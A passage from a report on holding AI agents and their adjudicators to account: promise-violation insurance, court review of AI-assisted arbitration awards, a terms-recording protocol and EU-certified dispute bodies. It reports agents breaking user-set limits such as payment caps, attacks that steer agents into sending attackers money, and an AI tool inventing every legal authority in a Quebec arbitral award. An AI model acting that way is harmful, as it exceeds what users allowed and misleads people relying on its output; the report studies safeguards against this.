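Hua and colleagues' main proposal is to pay users when an agent breaks a specific promise, such as "send no payment above $100". The agent's provider deposits money and fixes the payout in advance. Software records the agent's actions and sends the user signed fingerprints of the record, so the provider can't change it later without detection. A user who makes a claim posts a bond, and an independent verifier runs the agreed check. If the provider doesn't produce a matching record within three days, the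 user wins.

In tests on recorded agent tasks, the system caught at least one violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained any, and wrongly reported a violation in 6.7% of the others. The first figure depends heavily on one benchmark, in which attackers tried to make agents do specific things, such as send them money. The system caught more than 90% of the successful attacks in that benchmark. In the customer-service and office tasks, it caught violations in only 52 of the 282 runs that had them (18%). Changing the agents' software to record details such as the user's consent raised that to 59%.

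Hua and colleagues limit this insurance to rules that a program can check, so it could cover a promise to open every Instagram profile on the coffee list, but not a promise to include only businesses that the buyer would consider roasters. It also relies on the verifier being honest. A dishonest provider could break a promise to an account it controls and use that account's claim to empty the deposit before real users claim.

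Another proposal is for outside underwriters to charge a premium and reimburse users when an agent loses their money. *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?* (Lichtenberg, 2026) attributes the idea to researchers from Microsoft, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, who expect pricing the risk to be the main difficulty.

Compensating people for wrong rulings in small disputes would be cheap. In the invented marketplace, the 22 wrong panel rulings cost the losers $440 in total, less than half a cent for each of the 100,000 jobs. Finding those losers would be more expensive. An audit of 5% of the rulings would identify about one of the 22, and paying everyone who felt wronged would encourage people to complain.

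### What a court can do

If a panel's ruling counts as arbitration, a court can set it aside, but rarely because it was wrong. Section 10 of the US Federal Arbitration Act gives four grounds:

- One side obtained the award through corruption, fraud or similar means.
- An arbitrator was corrupt or clearly partial.
- The arbitrators refused to hear relevant evidence, unreasonably refused to postpone a hearing, or otherwise misbehaved in a way that harmed a party's rights.
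- The arbitrators exceeded their powers or failed to make a definite award.

In *Hall Street Associates v. Mattel* (2008), the Supreme Court held that parties can't add to these grounds by contract. A court could therefore overturn a ruling if the panel took a bribe, but not if it merely misunderstood the word "roaster". The Act also gives the loser only three months to begin a challenge, so a marketplace that audits its rulings once a year could uncover a bribe too late.

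Parties usually cannot sue an arbitrator over a decision, because American courts give arbitrators much the same immunity as judges. In *Corey v. New York Stock Exchange* (1982), a federal appeals court extended that immunity to the organisation running the arbitration. Immunity protects adjudicators from retaliation by losing parties, but it leaves removal and agreed penalties as the main ways to hold a careless adjudicator to account. It is unclear whether an anonymous juror or the operator of an AI panel would have the same protection.

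Many agent disputes are also too small for a federal court. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, a consumer asked a California federal court to set aside an award, alleging that the arbitrator had used ChatGPT to decide the case. Reynolds's *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award* reports that the arbitrator issued a 29-page award 15 days after the final brief, over the Christmas holidays. In December 2025 the court dismissed the petition without deciding whether the alleged use of AI mattered. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* reports that the case raised no question of federal law and involved less than the $75,000 needed for the court to hear it on other grounds. The coffee firm would have to go to a state court, where an hour of a lawyer's time would probably cost more than the list.

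In *ARIHQ v. Santé Québec*, a Canadian court annulled an arbitral award over the arbitrator's use of AI. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) reports that the sole arbitrator had dismissed a claim for 1.2 million Canadian dollars because it came too late. Every legal authority in the award was fictitious. The arbitrator said he had written the decision himself, then asked an AI tool to add references and trusted them without checking.

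The Quebec Superior Court annulled the award in April 2026, more than eight months after the arbitrator issued it, because the judge concluded that the arbitrator had improperly delegated part of the decision-making. The judge rejected the separate argument that the award violated public policy, since a legal error isn't a reason for annulment. The court accepted that arbitrators may use AI for assistance, and that an award might be upheld if the AI's role was minor. The parties had to appoint a new arbitrator and start again.

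Courts elsewhere might decide such a case differently. In England, the challenger would have to show that the tribunal might well have reached a different result without the irregularity. Mayer Brown notes that French law allows only a natural person to act as an arbitrator. A ruling by Stone's AI panel therefore might not count as an award in France.

The legal status of crowd juries is also in doubt. Horst Eidenmueller and Hochgürtel argue in *Guessing Is Not Judging* that Kleros jurors and UMA voters predict rather than judge, so their rulings aren't arbitral awards. If courts agree, winners won't be able to use the treaty that makes awards enforceable in more than 170 jurisdictions, and losers will have to rely on ordinary contract law instead of the procedure for annulling awards.

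Annulling the panel's ruling in court doesn't return the buyer's $60 if the escrow has already been released. The buyer still has to find the seller and make it pay the money back.

### Proving which terms applied

A court or auditor first needs to know what the parties agreed to. In June 2026 the American Arbitration Association and a company called Integra Ledger launched the Legal Context Protocol, an open standard for recording those terms. Google, IBM and Circle are among its founding contributors.

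A seller publishes a small file with a link to its legal terms at a standard web address. Before paying, the buyer's agent retrieves the terms for that transaction and checks them against a fingerprint the seller has quoted. If they match, the fingerprint goes into the payment record and each side keeps a copy of the terms, so either can later prove that its copy is the right one. The terms can name the governing law and how to resolve disputes.

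The American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* states that the record "does not make an agreement enforceable". In the coffee case, the record would prove that the brief asked for "coffee roasters" and which panel had authority to decide, but it wouldn't settle whether a café with a house roast qualifies. An auditor could use it to check that the panel had applied the right version of the terms, but if both sides lost their copies, the fingerprint couldn't restore the text.

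### Certifying private dispute bodies

The European Union has tested a stronger form of outside control in Article 21 of its Digital Services Act. People can challenge a social media platform's decision, such as removing a post or suspending an account, before a private dispute body certified by a national regulator. The body must be independent of both sides, have relevant expertise and pay its decision-makers in a way that doesn't depend on who wins. It must also report its cases, outcomes and average decision time every year. Its certificate lasts up to five years, and the regulator can withdraw it.

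A certified dispute body must be free for users or charge them only "a nominal fee" (Hughes 2026, *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up*). If the user wins, the platform pays the body's fees. If the platform wins, the user normally doesn't have to cover its costs. This makes small complaints affordable, but users choose which certified body hears them. A body could therefore attract more cases and fees by siding with users, an incentive opposite to the pressure on arbitrators in American brokerage disputes.

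Appeals Centre Europe, which Hughes runs, is certified in Ireland. It received nearly 10,000 disputes between November 2024 and August 2025, of which more than 3,300 were within its scope, according to Irish Legal News' *Social media platforms failing to co-operate with dispute settlement body*. It issued about 1,500 decisions in that time. Its *Transparency Report* (2026), for the year to March 2026, lists six platforms: Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube.

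Certified bodies handle far fewer disputes than the platforms' own appeal systems. They reviewed just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025. The European Commission counts 165 million decisions that users have appealed to the platforms under the Act, of which the platforms reversed 30%. The 30% isn't an error rate for content moderation, because users chose which decisions to appeal.

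Compliance is the model's main weakness. Platforms must engage with the dispute bodies in good faith, but the bodies' decisions don't bind them. Appeals Centre Europe complained that some platforms, YouTube in particular, weren't cooperating. YouTube replied that the centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed for sharing users' data, The Sun (Malaysia) reported. Without that data, a dispute body may be unable to see the post it has to judge. In January 2026 the Commission was moving ahead with a study of the bodies' costs, access to data and enforcement (Tar, 2026, *EU DSA dispute settlement study includes focus on platform data and enforcement*).

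An agent marketplace has more power over the parties, because it controls the escrow and can rule against a side that withholds evidence. It could copy the EU's certification, pay rules and annual reports while avoiding much of the compliance problem. But the Act's annual reports cover caseloads, outcomes and delays, not accuracy. A regulator that wanted to know how often a marketplace's adjudicators were wrong would also have to require random audits and choose the auditors itself.
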